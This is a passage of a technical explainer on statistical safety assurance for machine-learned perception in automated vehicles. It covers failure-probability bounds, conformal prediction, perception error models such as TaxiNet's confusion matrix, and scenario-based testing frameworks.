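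Resampling works well for scores such as mAP, but it can't bound the probability of a failure that never occurred in the test data. If the original sample has no failures, neither does any resample, so the interval contains only zero. Testers then need the exact bound, with each clip or drive counted as one trial.

### Weighting by real use

If the test set has a different mix of conditions from real driving, testers can divide the ODD into cells, estimate the miss probability pᵢ in each, and weight it by the cell's share wᵢ of real encounters:

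p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

In the following invented example, the detector misses nobody in 30,000 independent encounters.

| Cell | Share of real use | Test encounters | Upper bound for the cell | Share × bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 75% | 19,950 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Day, rain | 12% | 6,000 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Night, dry | 12% | 4,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
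| Night, rain | 1% | 50 | 8.4 × 10⁻² | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| **Total** | 100% | 30,000 | | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

Dividing the 5 per cent error probability equally among the four cells gives each bound 1.25 per cent, so all four bounds hold at once with at least 95 per cent confidence. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses the same division, known as a union bound, for detection probabilities in many cells. The union bound remains valid if the errors of the cell bounds are correlated. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that these errors typically are correlated, and that further assumptions, if defensible, would allow a tighter result.

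The total is twelve times the 10⁻⁴ that the rule of three gives for the pooled data. Night rain accounts for 1 per cent of real use but more than two thirds of the bound. Adding the cell bounds is pessimistic, because all four cells are unlikely to be at their limits together. A tighter bound is the highest overall miss rate that any combination of cell miss probabilities can give while still having a 5 per cent chance of producing 30,000 clean encounters. This bound is 5.8 × 10⁻⁴, and it is reached when every miss happens at night in the rain.

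More tests in that cell would therefore reduce the total in the table far more than tests elsewhere. Another 950 clean encounters in night rain would reduce it from 1.2 × 10⁻³ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, while another 950 in dry daylight would reduce it by less than 1 per cent. Testers can oversample the rare cell because the weights correct for it. Importance sampling in simulation extends this idea.

The weights also need evidence. If night rain turns out to be 2 per cent of real use rather than 1 per cent, its contribution doubles. The encounters within a cell must also be typical of that cell, so fifty recordings from one well-lit street do not represent night rain in general. Finer cells make this easier to achieve but leave less data in each. With 1,000 equally common cells of 30 failure-free encounters each, adding the weighted cell bounds would give an overall bound of about 28 per cent, which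 is too high to be useful.

Peper and colleagues checked whether error intervals from one environment still held in another. They summarized the results by the median over all cells because cells with few observations gave very low confidence. The median is stable, but it describes only half of the cells. If a detector became worse only in night rain, the median might not change.

### Cells with a single correct answer

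In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues use much smaller cells, in which every input should have the same correct label. They estimate the probability that a classifier will misclassify the next random input, and demonstrate the method on a toy problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes.

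They first find the smallest distance between points of different classes, 0.004013 for a square of side 1, and divide the square into 250 × 250 cells of width 0.004. They then use the collected points to estimate a smooth density, which gives the probability that a real input falls into each cell. Next, they draw random points inside each cell and count how many the network misclassifies. Finally, they multiply each cell's error rate by its probability, add the products, and combine the uncertainties of both estimates into an upper bound.

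A cell that contains collected points takes its correct label from them. If it contains points of both classes, Dong and colleagues count the whole cell as wrong. An empty cell takes the label the network gives most often.

| Data | Ordinary test error | Cell average, equal weights | Cell average, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse synthetic data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
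| Dense synthetic data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens problem, weighting inputs by how common they are gives a higher estimate than an equal-weight average, because the network makes mistakes in the region where inputs are most common.

The gap between the method's estimate and the ordinary test error is harder to accept. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, both estimate the same probability. Yet the test error is almost four times as high as the method's estimate in the Siemens problem and ten times as high with sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' robustness. The rule for empty cells may also contribute, since it gives a network a perfect score in an empty cell even if the network is wrong everywhere in it. The gap is smallest with dense data, which fits this explanation.

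The reported 97.5 per cent upper bounds also look too tight. For the Siemens problem, the estimate is 0.4891 per cent and the bound is 0.4899 per cent. These numbers agree with the stated formula only if the column labelled variance contains standard errors. If it contains variances, the bound should be about 0.88 per cent.

For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with a second network, estimate the density in that compressed space, and test only a random sample of cells. They applied this method to object detectors on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a small ground robot that recognizes traffic signs. Training on deliberately perturbed images lowered the estimated failure probability on the underwater vehicle. On the ground robot, the same kind of training cut the detector's mAP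 from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that such training can harm reliability.

The method is not yet suited to street scenes. It covers classification but not localization, timing or tracking, and for the underwater vehicle Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one label. They concede that the independence of the cell estimates is hard to justify. The open difficulties they list include learning the operational profile from sparse data and finding the correct label for unlabelled inputs.

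### Using one test set for many versions

Developers often test every new version of a network on the same data. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a true miss probability just above 10⁻⁴. Each version has an almost 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. If the versions' misses are unrelated, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one version completes the test without a miss, and the developers will want to release that version.

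The union bound corrects for this if the number of versions is fixed in advance. Each of the 20 versions gets an error probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability then rises from 3/n to 6/n, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ for 30,000 encounters. Separate test sets require much more data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculates that using both the correction and a separate test set for each of two redundant subsystems multiplies the required data by up to 2.46.

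The correction still works if the developers learn only that a version failed, improve it using other data, and stop at the first version that passes. It is no longer valid if they look at the missed encounters. Suppose version 1 misses six pedestrians, the developers add those six encounters to the training data, and version 2 detects all 30,000. Version 2 may have learned to recognize hidden pedestrians better, or it may only have memorized those six. In either case, its perfect score on the old test gives no valid bound on its failure probability.

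Developers can keep the old encounters to check that known errors do not return. The bound requires a test set that nobody has used for training or debugging, and developers need to replace that set once its individual failures have influenced the network.

### Conformal prediction

A bound on the miss probability applies to the detector as a whole, but a planner also needs a margin of error for each output. Conformal prediction provides one, with a guarantee that does not depend on how the network works.

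Take a detector that estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Testers collect n calibration encounters that played no part in training and take one frame from each. For each frame they calculate a score, here the absolute difference between estimated and true distance. To allow an error rate α, they sort the scores and take the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

This score, q, is the margin on either side of every later output. With 999 encounters and α = 0.05, k is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 1.8 m and the detector reports a pedestrian at 24 m, the interval runs from 22.2 to 25.8 m.

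The interval contains the true distance of a new pedestrian with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided that the calibration encounters and the new one are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 950 with a probability of 95 per cent.

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new encounters. For any one set of 999, the true coverage will usually be between 93.6 and 96.3 per cent. Testers who want confidence in the coverage they get from their own set can choose a larger k, using the same Beta distribution as for the Clopper-Pearson bound.

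The coverage guarantee is also an average over conditions. If 90 per cent of encounters happen by day and the intervals are right in 98 per cent of those, they can be wrong in 32 per cent of night encounters and still reach 95 per cent overall. Testers can calibrate day and night separately, but each condition then needs enough data. With the 50 encounters in night rain, they could not guarantee an error rate below 1/51, or about 2 per cent. For a lower rate, k would exceed n, and the only valid interval would be infinitely wide. An error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ would take about five million calibration encounters, so conformal prediction still needs a very large amount of data for rare failures.

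The guarantee does not hold if the data shift after calibration. If testers calibrate in clear air and the vehicle drives into fog, errors in the new frames may be larger than almost all the calibration errors, and the ranking argument no longer applies. Consecutive frames are also a problem because they are correlated. If the planner relies on the interval throughout an encounter, testers should use the largest error in each encounter as that encounter's score.

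A margin around a reported distance also does not cover a pedestrian the detector never reports. Testers can include misses by giving them an infinite score, but q becomes infinite once misses exceed roughly a share α of the calibration encounters. Proofs about the whole vehicle can use conformal margins as limits on perception error if they treat missed objects separately.

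## How perception errors become vehicle failures

In the pedestrian example, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter depends on the assumption that one missed encounter in ten ends in a collision. To calculate that share instead of assuming it, engineers have to work out how the planner and the vehicle respond to perception errors. The same error can be harmless or fatal, depending on when it occurs, how long it lasts and what the vehicle is doing.

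In a car travelling at 50 km/h, a detector can miss a pedestrian 60 m away for one frame without consequence. If it first detects the pedestrian at 10 m, about half the stopping distance, the car cannot stop in time even with maximum braking.

The duration of an error matters in a similar way. Suppose perception gets the car's heading wrong by 1° in every frame and the controller relies on that estimate alone. The mean absolute error is 1° whether or not the error changes sign. If the sign changes from frame to frame, the effects largely cancel, but if it stays the same, the car drifts sideways by 24 cm per second and is 1.5 m from the lane centre after about six seconds.

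### Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree

An open-loop test cannot reveal this drift, because the car never leaves the recorded path. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop tests on three public networks that turn camera images directly into steering angles. These networks have no separate perception component, but their errors also change the images the camera records next.

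The researchers generated random driving scenarios in a commercial simulator, with different roads, weather and traffic, and used each scenario in two tests. In the open-loop test, the network received images from a correctly driven route, and the researchers measured its average steering error. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car, and driving 1.5 m or more from the lane centre counted as a safety violation.

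The study covered more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours to simulate. Every scenario with large errors in the open-loop test also had severe violations in the closed-loop test, but many closed-loop violations occurred in scenarios with small open-loop errors. In an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), every disagreement between the two tests was of this second kind, because small errors accumulated only when the network was steering.

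Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which engineers could skip the closed-loop test, but found none that predicted agreement between the open-loop and closed-loop tests with a probability above 71 per cent. For these networks, a good open-loop result was weak evidence of safety, although a bad one was enough to reject a scenario.

Schreier and colleagues compared whole detectors over many routes and found correlations of about 0.9 between detector scores and collisions. Ul Haq and colleagues compared individual scenarios, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A score can rank detectors well even if it can't be used to predict the situations in which a given detector will cause a crash.

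### An error model in place of the camera and network

Closed-loop simulation with rendered images is slow, and it cannot cover every sequence of errors. A perception error model replaces the images and the perception component with a table or formula that gives the probability of each perception output for each true state of the vehicle. Engineers fit it to test data and combine it with a model of the controller and the vehicle. They can then calculate the probability of an unsafe state, or draw random errors from the error model to search for rare failures.

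Much of this work uses TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error (its distance from the centreline, in metres) and heading error (its angle to the centreline, in degrees). A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked with Boeing to define two kinds of failure. One is a cross-track error of more than 8 m, which puts the aircraft off the taxiway. The other is a heading error of more than 35°, which is hard to recover from.

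They divided the estimates into a few classes and counted TaxiNet's outputs on 11,108 labelled images. The result for heading is a confusion matrix, a table of true against reported classes:

| True heading class | Reported 0 | Reported 1 | Reported 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (7,035 images) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| 1 (2,101 images) | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| 2 (1,972 images) | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

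The percentages in each row are the error model. TaxiNet classifies 70 per cent of images correctly overall, but 95.7 per cent in class 1 and 51.6 per cent in class 2. The accuracy of its position estimates varies even more. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network is correct 96.2 per cent of the time in one cross-track class and 31.9 per cent in another.

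The size of the table depends on the number of classes, not on the number of parameters in the network, which may be in the millions. Engineers can make the table without access to the inside of the network.

### A small Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues combined their error model with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another at each step. They used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a given state from these fixed probabilities, without random trials.

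A smaller chain shows the calculation using TaxiNet's measured heading probabilities, but with an invented controller, aircraft and meaning for each class. Class 0 means the aircraft is pointing straight, class 1 means it has turned left, and class 2 means it has turned right. The controller always steers against the reported deviation.

If the aircraft is straight and TaxiNet reports "left", the controller steers right and turns the aircraft right. A correct report then brings it back to straight, a report of "straight" leaves it turned right, and another report of "left" makes the controller steer further right, past the 35° limit. The chain is kept small by assuming that a straight aircraft stays straight when TaxiNet reports "right".

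| From | To straight | To turned right | To beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.696 | 0.304 | 0 |
| Turned right | 0.516 | 0.377 | 0.107 |
| Beyond the limit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An aircraft that starts straight cannot fail in one step. The probability that it fails within two steps is 0.304 × 0.107 = 0.033. Repeating the multiplication gives 0.067 within three steps, 0.28 within ten and 0.66 within thirty. These probabilities are high because a single wrong report has a large effect in this chain, whereas a real controller would make smaller corrections.

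*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) notes that in many systems, including automatic taxiing, the failure probability approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. The paper therefore calculates failure probabilities for only 1 to 30 steps.

The chain also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a second network outputs "straight" for the 211 images of right turns that TaxiNet labels "left". These outputs are also wrong, so its accuracy is still 70 per cent. But an aircraft turned to the right would never steer further right, and the aircraft's probability of failure in this chain would be zero.

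### Errors that persist

The chain draws a new error at every step, independently of the last, but on a real taxiway the same low sun may affect every image for a minute.

At the opposite extreme, the light on a given day fixes what TaxiNet reports for each heading during the whole run. The aircraft then fails only if the light makes TaxiNet report both "straight" and "right" as "left". If these two errors are independent of each other, the probability is 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3 per cent, however long the run lasts, compared with 28 per cent for ten independent steps. In the pedestrian example, persistent errors made failure more likely, because the detector had to fail in five frames in a row to miss the encounter. Whether assuming independent errors is cautious therefore depends on how many errors it takes to cause a failure.

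The assumption that images are independent also affects the safety check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet. They derived rules from the network that identify images on which its output is more likely to be correct, and 82.1 per cent of the images passed. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode. If the images were independent, the probability of three failures in a row would be 0.6 per cent. But if glare caused the first failure, the next two images will probably show the same glare, which makes three failures in a row more likely.

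Their model also makes the simplifying assumption that errors in position and heading are independent. They note that a single table for both would be more precise, although it would spread the same images over more cells.

### Carrying statistical uncertainty into the safety bound

The entries of a confusion matrix are estimates from a limited number of images. In the small chain, the aircraft fails when TaxiNet reports a right turn as "left", which happened in 211 of 1,972 images. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this probability is about 9 to 12 per cent. If the probability of reporting "straight" offsets the change and everything else stays the same, the failure probability over ten steps is between 25 and 31 per cent. With 11 such errors in 100 images, the interval would be 6 to 19 per cent, and the failure probability would be between 16 and 43 per cent.

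Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated intervals of this kind for the whole system. Peper and colleagues added a check of whether the error model still fits in a new environment. Their method needs pairs of true and estimated states from test runs, and the exact controller and equations of motion. They divide the possible states into small tiles and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate in each tile.

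The result is an interval Markov decision process, a Markov model with ranges in place of fixed probabilities. It also leaves some moves open, because the tile a vehicle reaches next may depend on where it is within its current tile. PRISM then finds the combination of probabilities and moves that is worst for safety. This guarantees, with confidence 1 − α in the data, that a run is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β.

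This guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once. The published procedure divides α among the possible estimates within one tile, but not among the tiles, so with hundreds of tiles the joint confidence could be well below 1 − α.

The main case study is a simulated vehicle in a 12-by-12-unit square. It has to come within 2 units of a target in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates per tile, the guaranteed probability of success from the usual starting point was 0.69. The vehicle succeeded in every simulated run, which puts the true probability above 0.99.

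The bound is so much lower because the calculation assumes the worst case in every tile. Although the model covered all the observed runs, it allowed about five times as many moves from each tile as the real system made. The bound also depends heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, it was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide and 0.9998 with tiles half a unit wide. The 0.9998 is hard to reconcile with the 0.69 reported for the same tile size.

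Peper and colleagues also tested mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must gain speed on the opposite slope before it can climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from images. From two of the starting states they verified, the guaranteed probability of reaching the top was 0.9991. But in both, the car was already near the top and moving towards it at or near full speed, so the result is little evidence of how the system handles the difficult part of the task.

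### Error bounds that depend on the vehicle's state

Another approach bounds the error instead of modelling its whole distribution. If a controller keeps the estimated position within 0.3 m of the lane centre, and the estimate is never more than 0.2 m wrong, the car stays within 0.5 m of the centre. Reachability analysis extends this reasoning over time. At each step, it calculates a set of states that must contain the vehicle's state as long as the errors stay within these bounds. If none of the sets touches a wall, the vehicle will not hit one under those conditions.

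Conformal prediction can provide these bounds, but a single bound for the whole route must cover the hardest part of it. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate a separate bound for each region of the state space. For each region, they use only the largest error from each calibration run. They divide the permitted 5 per cent error probability among the regions, and they use one set of runs to choose the regions and another to set the bounds.

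The method needs recorded runs with true and estimated states, plus known equations for the controller and the vehicle. It guarantees that a new run has at least a 95 per cent probability of staying inside the calculated sets at every step. This guarantee applies only if the new run uses the same controller as the recorded runs and its starting position and errors come from the same distribution.

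Geng and colleagues applied the method to mountain car with blurred images and to a tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner. They generated 4,000 runs of each and kept half for testing. The table compares their smallest sets with the smallest from an earlier method, which varies the bound by time instead of by state.

| | Mountain car, by state | Mountain car, by time | Racing car, by state | Racing car, by time |
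|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Closest verified distance to a wall | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For mountain car, the sets are 21 per cent smaller, but they took five times as long to calculate. With two regions instead of seven, they were much larger than those of the earlier method. For the racing car, the sets are barely smaller in total, and the larger distance to the wall is more useful. Its coverage of 97.5 per cent exceeds the 95 per cent target, probably because the union bound over regions is conservative.

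Much of the computing time for the racing car comes from its controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. When the error bound makes the direction uncertain, the analysis has to follow both branches. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to save time. With at most 25 branches per step instead of 300, the calculation took 49 hours, but the verified distance to the wall fell to 9 cm.

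A guarantee of 95 per cent per run is also far below what a road vehicle needs. Conformal prediction needs five million calibration runs for an error probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷, or about 45 million with nine regions of equal confidence.

### When the error model no longer fits

The main objection to all these methods is that their guarantees hold only while the error model describes the conditions the vehicle meets. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the test images are an independent sample from it. Suppose a wet taxiway doubles the probability that TaxiNet reports a right turn as "left", and the probability that it reports "straight" falls by the same amount. In the small chain, the failure probability over ten steps then rises from 28 to 46 per cent. The interval of 25 to 31 per cent does not account for this change, because it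 covers only the uncertainty from a limited number of dry images.

In the mountain car study, Geng and colleagues used blurred images for both calibration and testing. The results show that the method works for a known blur, but not what happens if blur appears only after calibration, so they do not answer the objection either.

Peper and colleagues partly answer the objection. They collect runs in the new environment and use the counts to calculate, for each tile, the probability that the new error distribution lies within the old intervals. They use the median over all tiles to measure how well the old model fits. The median was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four datasets from the original environment. It was 0.0000 in ten environments where they added a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units to the estimates, and the vehicle's success rate in those environments fell to between 3 and 51 per cent.

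The check therefore detected severe changes. However, Peper and colleagues left out errors between 0 and 2.45 units because they could not clearly classify those environments as inside or outside the model. Engineers would most need the check in that range, since they would notice a success rate of 40 per cent without it. Even where nothing had changed, the median confidence that the old safety bound still applied was only 65 to 78 per cent.

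The check also needs true states from the new environment, so engineers have to collect labelled data there before they can rely on the bound. If the model no longer fits, they have to build a new one. If fog arrives halfway through a journey, a check made before departure does not help. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) instead predict safety during operation from recent images, but they had to adapt their predictor because changed conditions made its probabilities unreliable.

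A vehicle's own actions can also change the distribution of its inputs. Scarbro and colleagues tested an aircraft taxiing system in simulation, with a small robot in place of the aircraft. Their network outputs a set of possible states, and a filter permits only actions that are safe enough for every state in the set. Larger sets reduced failures but more often left the robot with no permitted action. The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but a robot with the filter visits some positions more often than others. In operation, the sets may therefore contain the true state less often than the stated coverage. A confusion matrix is less sensitive to this problem because it has a separate row of error rates for each state, and visiting a state more often does not change those rates.

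TaxiNet estimates only two quantities. For a street scene, the error model also has to include missed and phantom objects, how long these errors last, and how they depend on distance, occlusion and light. Mountain car, which has two quantities, needed 1,008 tiles with 100 images each. Adding three quantities with ten levels each would raise this to about a million tiles and 100 million images.

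## Scenario-based testing

A street scene has too many variables for anyone to test every combination. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose situations that matter for safety, vary them deliberately, and plan the tests around them instead of around the distance driven. A car might drive for years before a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at dusk in rain. A test team can stage that scene on a test track with a dummy, or in a simulator, and repeat it after every change to the detector. According to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), distance-based testing has to start again after a change to the system, and even a long drive does not guarantee that the car has met every condition that affects its safety.

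### From a sentence to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes describing scenarios at three levels of detail, because hazard analysts discuss situations in ordinary language but test software needs numbers. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario fixes every parameter to one value.

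The functional scenario for the pedestrian and the van is "At dusk in rain, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into the path of the car." The table shows how engineers might continue from there. Its values are invented.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance at which the pedestrian emerges | 10–40 m | 20 m |
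| Pedestrian's speed | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Pedestrian's height | 1.0–1.9 m | 1.2 m |
| Light reflected by clothing | 5–60% | 10% |
| Rain | 1–20 mm/h | 4 mm/h |
| Light on the road | 1–400 lux | 20 lux |

A logical scenario can also specify how likely each value is and how the parameters depend on one another, for example that short pedestrians tend to walk more slowly. Menzel and colleagues made this information optional. Engineers can generate tests without it, but they need it to calculate a failure rate from those tests.

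The terms have since become less consistent. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) describes an additional "abstract" level between the functional and logical ones. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that a "concrete" scenario may fix either a few attributes or the full trajectory of everyone in the scene. This matters when two teams compare results, because if the scenario fixes only a pedestrian's starting speed, one simulator may make the pedestrian hesitate and another may not.

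A concrete scenario becomes a test case once engineers add the expected behaviour. For perception, they also need criteria for scoring the output and reference data to score it against. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) organises the literature on perception tests around criteria, scenarios and reference data. In the van scene, the criterion might be that the component reports the pedestrian within 0.3 s after they become half visible, and the reference might be the measured position of the dummy.

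If testers choose the values badly, they learn nothing about perception from the test. Suppose the car is 1.8 m wide and passes the van with a gap of 1.1 m. At 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian enters the car's path after 0.8 s and leaves it after 2.1 s. If the car is more than 23 m away when the pedestrian emerges, the pedestrian has crossed before it arrives, and the car avoids a collision even if the detector misses them. If the car is less than 14 m away, it cannot stop in time with the 0.3 s delay and 6 m/s² braking assumed earlier. Rain narrows the useful range, because a car braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs 19 m to stop. If testers spread the distances evenly between 10 and 40 m, prompt detection makes the difference between a collision and a full stop in only about one wet run in seven. Testers therefore have to score detections as well as collisions.

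### Six layers of a scene

Engineers who describe a scene from memory tend to leave parts out. The German research project PEGASUS introduced a six-layer checklist for highways, and *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to cities. The table applies the urban version to the van scene and adds examples of what affects a sensor.

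| Layer | In the van scene | What matters to a sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road and traffic guidance | Street, kerb, lane markings | Reflections from the road surface |
| 2. Roadside structures | Houses, street lamps, bus shelter | Contrast with the pedestrian, radar reflections from metal |
| 3. Temporary changes | Roadwork signs | Signs that hide part of the pedestrian |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Parked van, pedestrian, oncoming car | Size, clothing, colour, position |
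| 5. Environment | Dusk, rain, wet road | Brightness, glare, raindrops |
| 6. Digital information | Traffic light state, radio messages between vehicles | A warning about a pedestrian the sensors cannot see |

The parked van belongs to layer 4 because it could drive off. A street lamp belongs to layer 2 and its light to layer 5. These rules let teams exchange descriptions and reuse individual layers, so one model of a street can be used with a hundred combinations of traffic and weather. A test of the motion planner may need only the road, the traffic guidance and the moving objects, whereas a perception test also needs the roadside and the weather.

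The model describes the scene the same way for every observer, so it does not include occlusion, which testers have to calculate from the positions. For example, a camera might be 2 m to the side of the van's outer edge and 19 m before its far end. If a pedestrian crosses 1 m beyond that end, the camera has no clear view of them until they are within about 10 cm of the line along the van's side.

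Scholtes and colleagues acknowledge that perception needs more detail than their model provides. For driving functions, it is often enough to specify the material of the road surface, but a sensor also responds to the materials of other objects, to reflections and to dirt. The detail needed depends on the system under test. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) notes that a scenario can omit a vehicle's colour if the system does not respond to it. For a camera detector, the colour of a van may determine whether a pedestrian in a grey coat stands out against it.

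### Listing triggering conditions by cause

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association derives its scenarios from physical effects rather than from general conditions such as "rain". That word is useful in a functional scenario, but it does not specify what a tester should vary. Rain weakens sensor signals, which the association lists as a perception disturbance, and reduces tyre grip, which it lists separately under vehicle control.

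The association divides perception disturbances into those that come from the sensor or vehicle and those from outside. It considers each type of sensor separately, because cameras use visible light, radar uses radio waves and lidar uses infrared light. Its camera models cover hidden objects, loss of contrast and overexposure. Its lidar models cover weak signals, noise and reflections from raindrops, and its radar models include unwanted reflections from the road and from structures.

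It helps to follow the signal from the sensor to the object and ask at each point what could go wrong. Applied to the van scene, this might give the following tests:

| Place of the cause | Triggering condition | Physical effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and its mounting | Heavy luggage tilts the car | The sensor points too high | Repeat the scene with the sensor tilted by 1° and 2° |
| Path to the object | Raindrops | Lidar signals weaken, and drops create false points | Increase the rain in steps from 1 to 20 mm/h |
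| Object | Dark, wet coat | Little light returns to the sensor | Reduce reflected light from 60 to 5% |
| Background | Headlights of an oncoming car | Bright areas overexpose the image | Add the car behind the pedestrian |

Testers can change one cause at a time to see how the detection distance falls as the rain gets heavier. They then combine causes, because a dark coat and heavy rain may each be harmless alone but not together. The traffic geometry must also vary. DIVP's *ADS Safety Assurance Initiative in Japan* (2025) describes a validation framework that combines traffic scenarios with "sensing weakness" scenarios for this purpose.

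Testers can also inject the effect directly into the sensor data, without simulating its cause. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024) did this for lidar in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*. They removed all points beyond a set distance to imitate fog or snow, added random points to imitate mirrors or water on the road, and moved the sensor to imitate potholes or poor calibration. This is quick, and one injected effect can represent several triggering conditions. But real fog weakens distant points gradually. It also affects the camera, so testing a car with both sensors requires matching changes to the data from each.

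ISO (2022) included this approach in ISO 34502, *Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Scenario based safety evaluation framework*. The standard covers only limited-access roads, where a pedestrian behind a parked van is not typical. The Japanese framework has covered ordinary roads since 2023 and added pedestrian scenarios in its 2026 edition.

ISO 34502 also has a more important limit for learned perception. Its scenario analysis covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not whether a machine-learning algorithm classifies a detected object correctly. A regulator can therefore use the same scenarios for cars with different software, but the scenarios don't cover a detector that misses people with umbrellas because its training data contained too few of them. This failure can happen even in perfect light with a clean lens. The Japanese association calls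 its set of scenarios finite and systematically comprehensive. That may be reasonable for the physics of the sensors, but it does not follow that the set covers the network's errors comprehensively.

ISO 34502 relies on a separate analysis of the system to find the network's own weaknesses. Developers might examine which kinds of pedestrians are rare in the training data and which ones the detector missed in earlier tests. If the detector has trouble with pedestrians carrying umbrellas, developers add umbrellas as a parameter in the van scene.

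### Where the scenarios come from

Experts can build scenarios by combining a few basic elements. Japan's SAKURA project combined road shape, the car's behaviour, and the pedestrian's position and behaviour into eight patterns. The project compared these patterns with crash types from Japanese and international sources and confirmed that they covered the crashes on straight roads and at intersections. This check is useful for traffic, but a pattern such as "pedestrian crosses in front of a car going straight" does not include a van, rain or dusk, so engineers still have to add those from the list of triggering conditions.

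Regulations can also be a starting point for scenarios. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* mentions a car manufacturer that derived logical scenarios from UN Regulation No. 157, which sets rules for automated lane keeping systems. For the same regulation, *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) takes concrete scenarios from highD, a collection of recorded highway traffic.

Recorded traffic provides realistic speeds and distances, but it often lacks the information needed to test perception. When Scholtes and colleagues used their six layers to describe a drone recording of an intersection, they could see that the road was dry and that objects cast shadows, but they found it difficult to describe the environment completely without further data. The Japanese association similarly objects that public driving data consist mostly of images and trajectories and often contain no information on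 why a sensor failed.

Crash data show which situations have injured people, but most of those crashes involved human drivers. The records are therefore little help in predicting errors that a perception component might make but an attentive driver would not, such as mistaking a picture of a runner on a bus shelter for a real person and braking.

Computer search can find difficult values within a logical scenario. A regular grid of tests can miss dangerous values that lie between its points. In the van scene, tests at 10, 25 and 40 m would all miss the range from 14 to 23 m in which detection decides the outcome. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites Mori and colleagues, who showed that a grid overlooked scenarios more critical than those it contained. Adaptive search avoids this by using earlier results to choose the next test.

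### How much of the scene the tests cover

Suppose engineers describe the van scene with ten factors and choose four values for each, such as four levels of rain. This gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute each, testing them all nonstop would take about two years.

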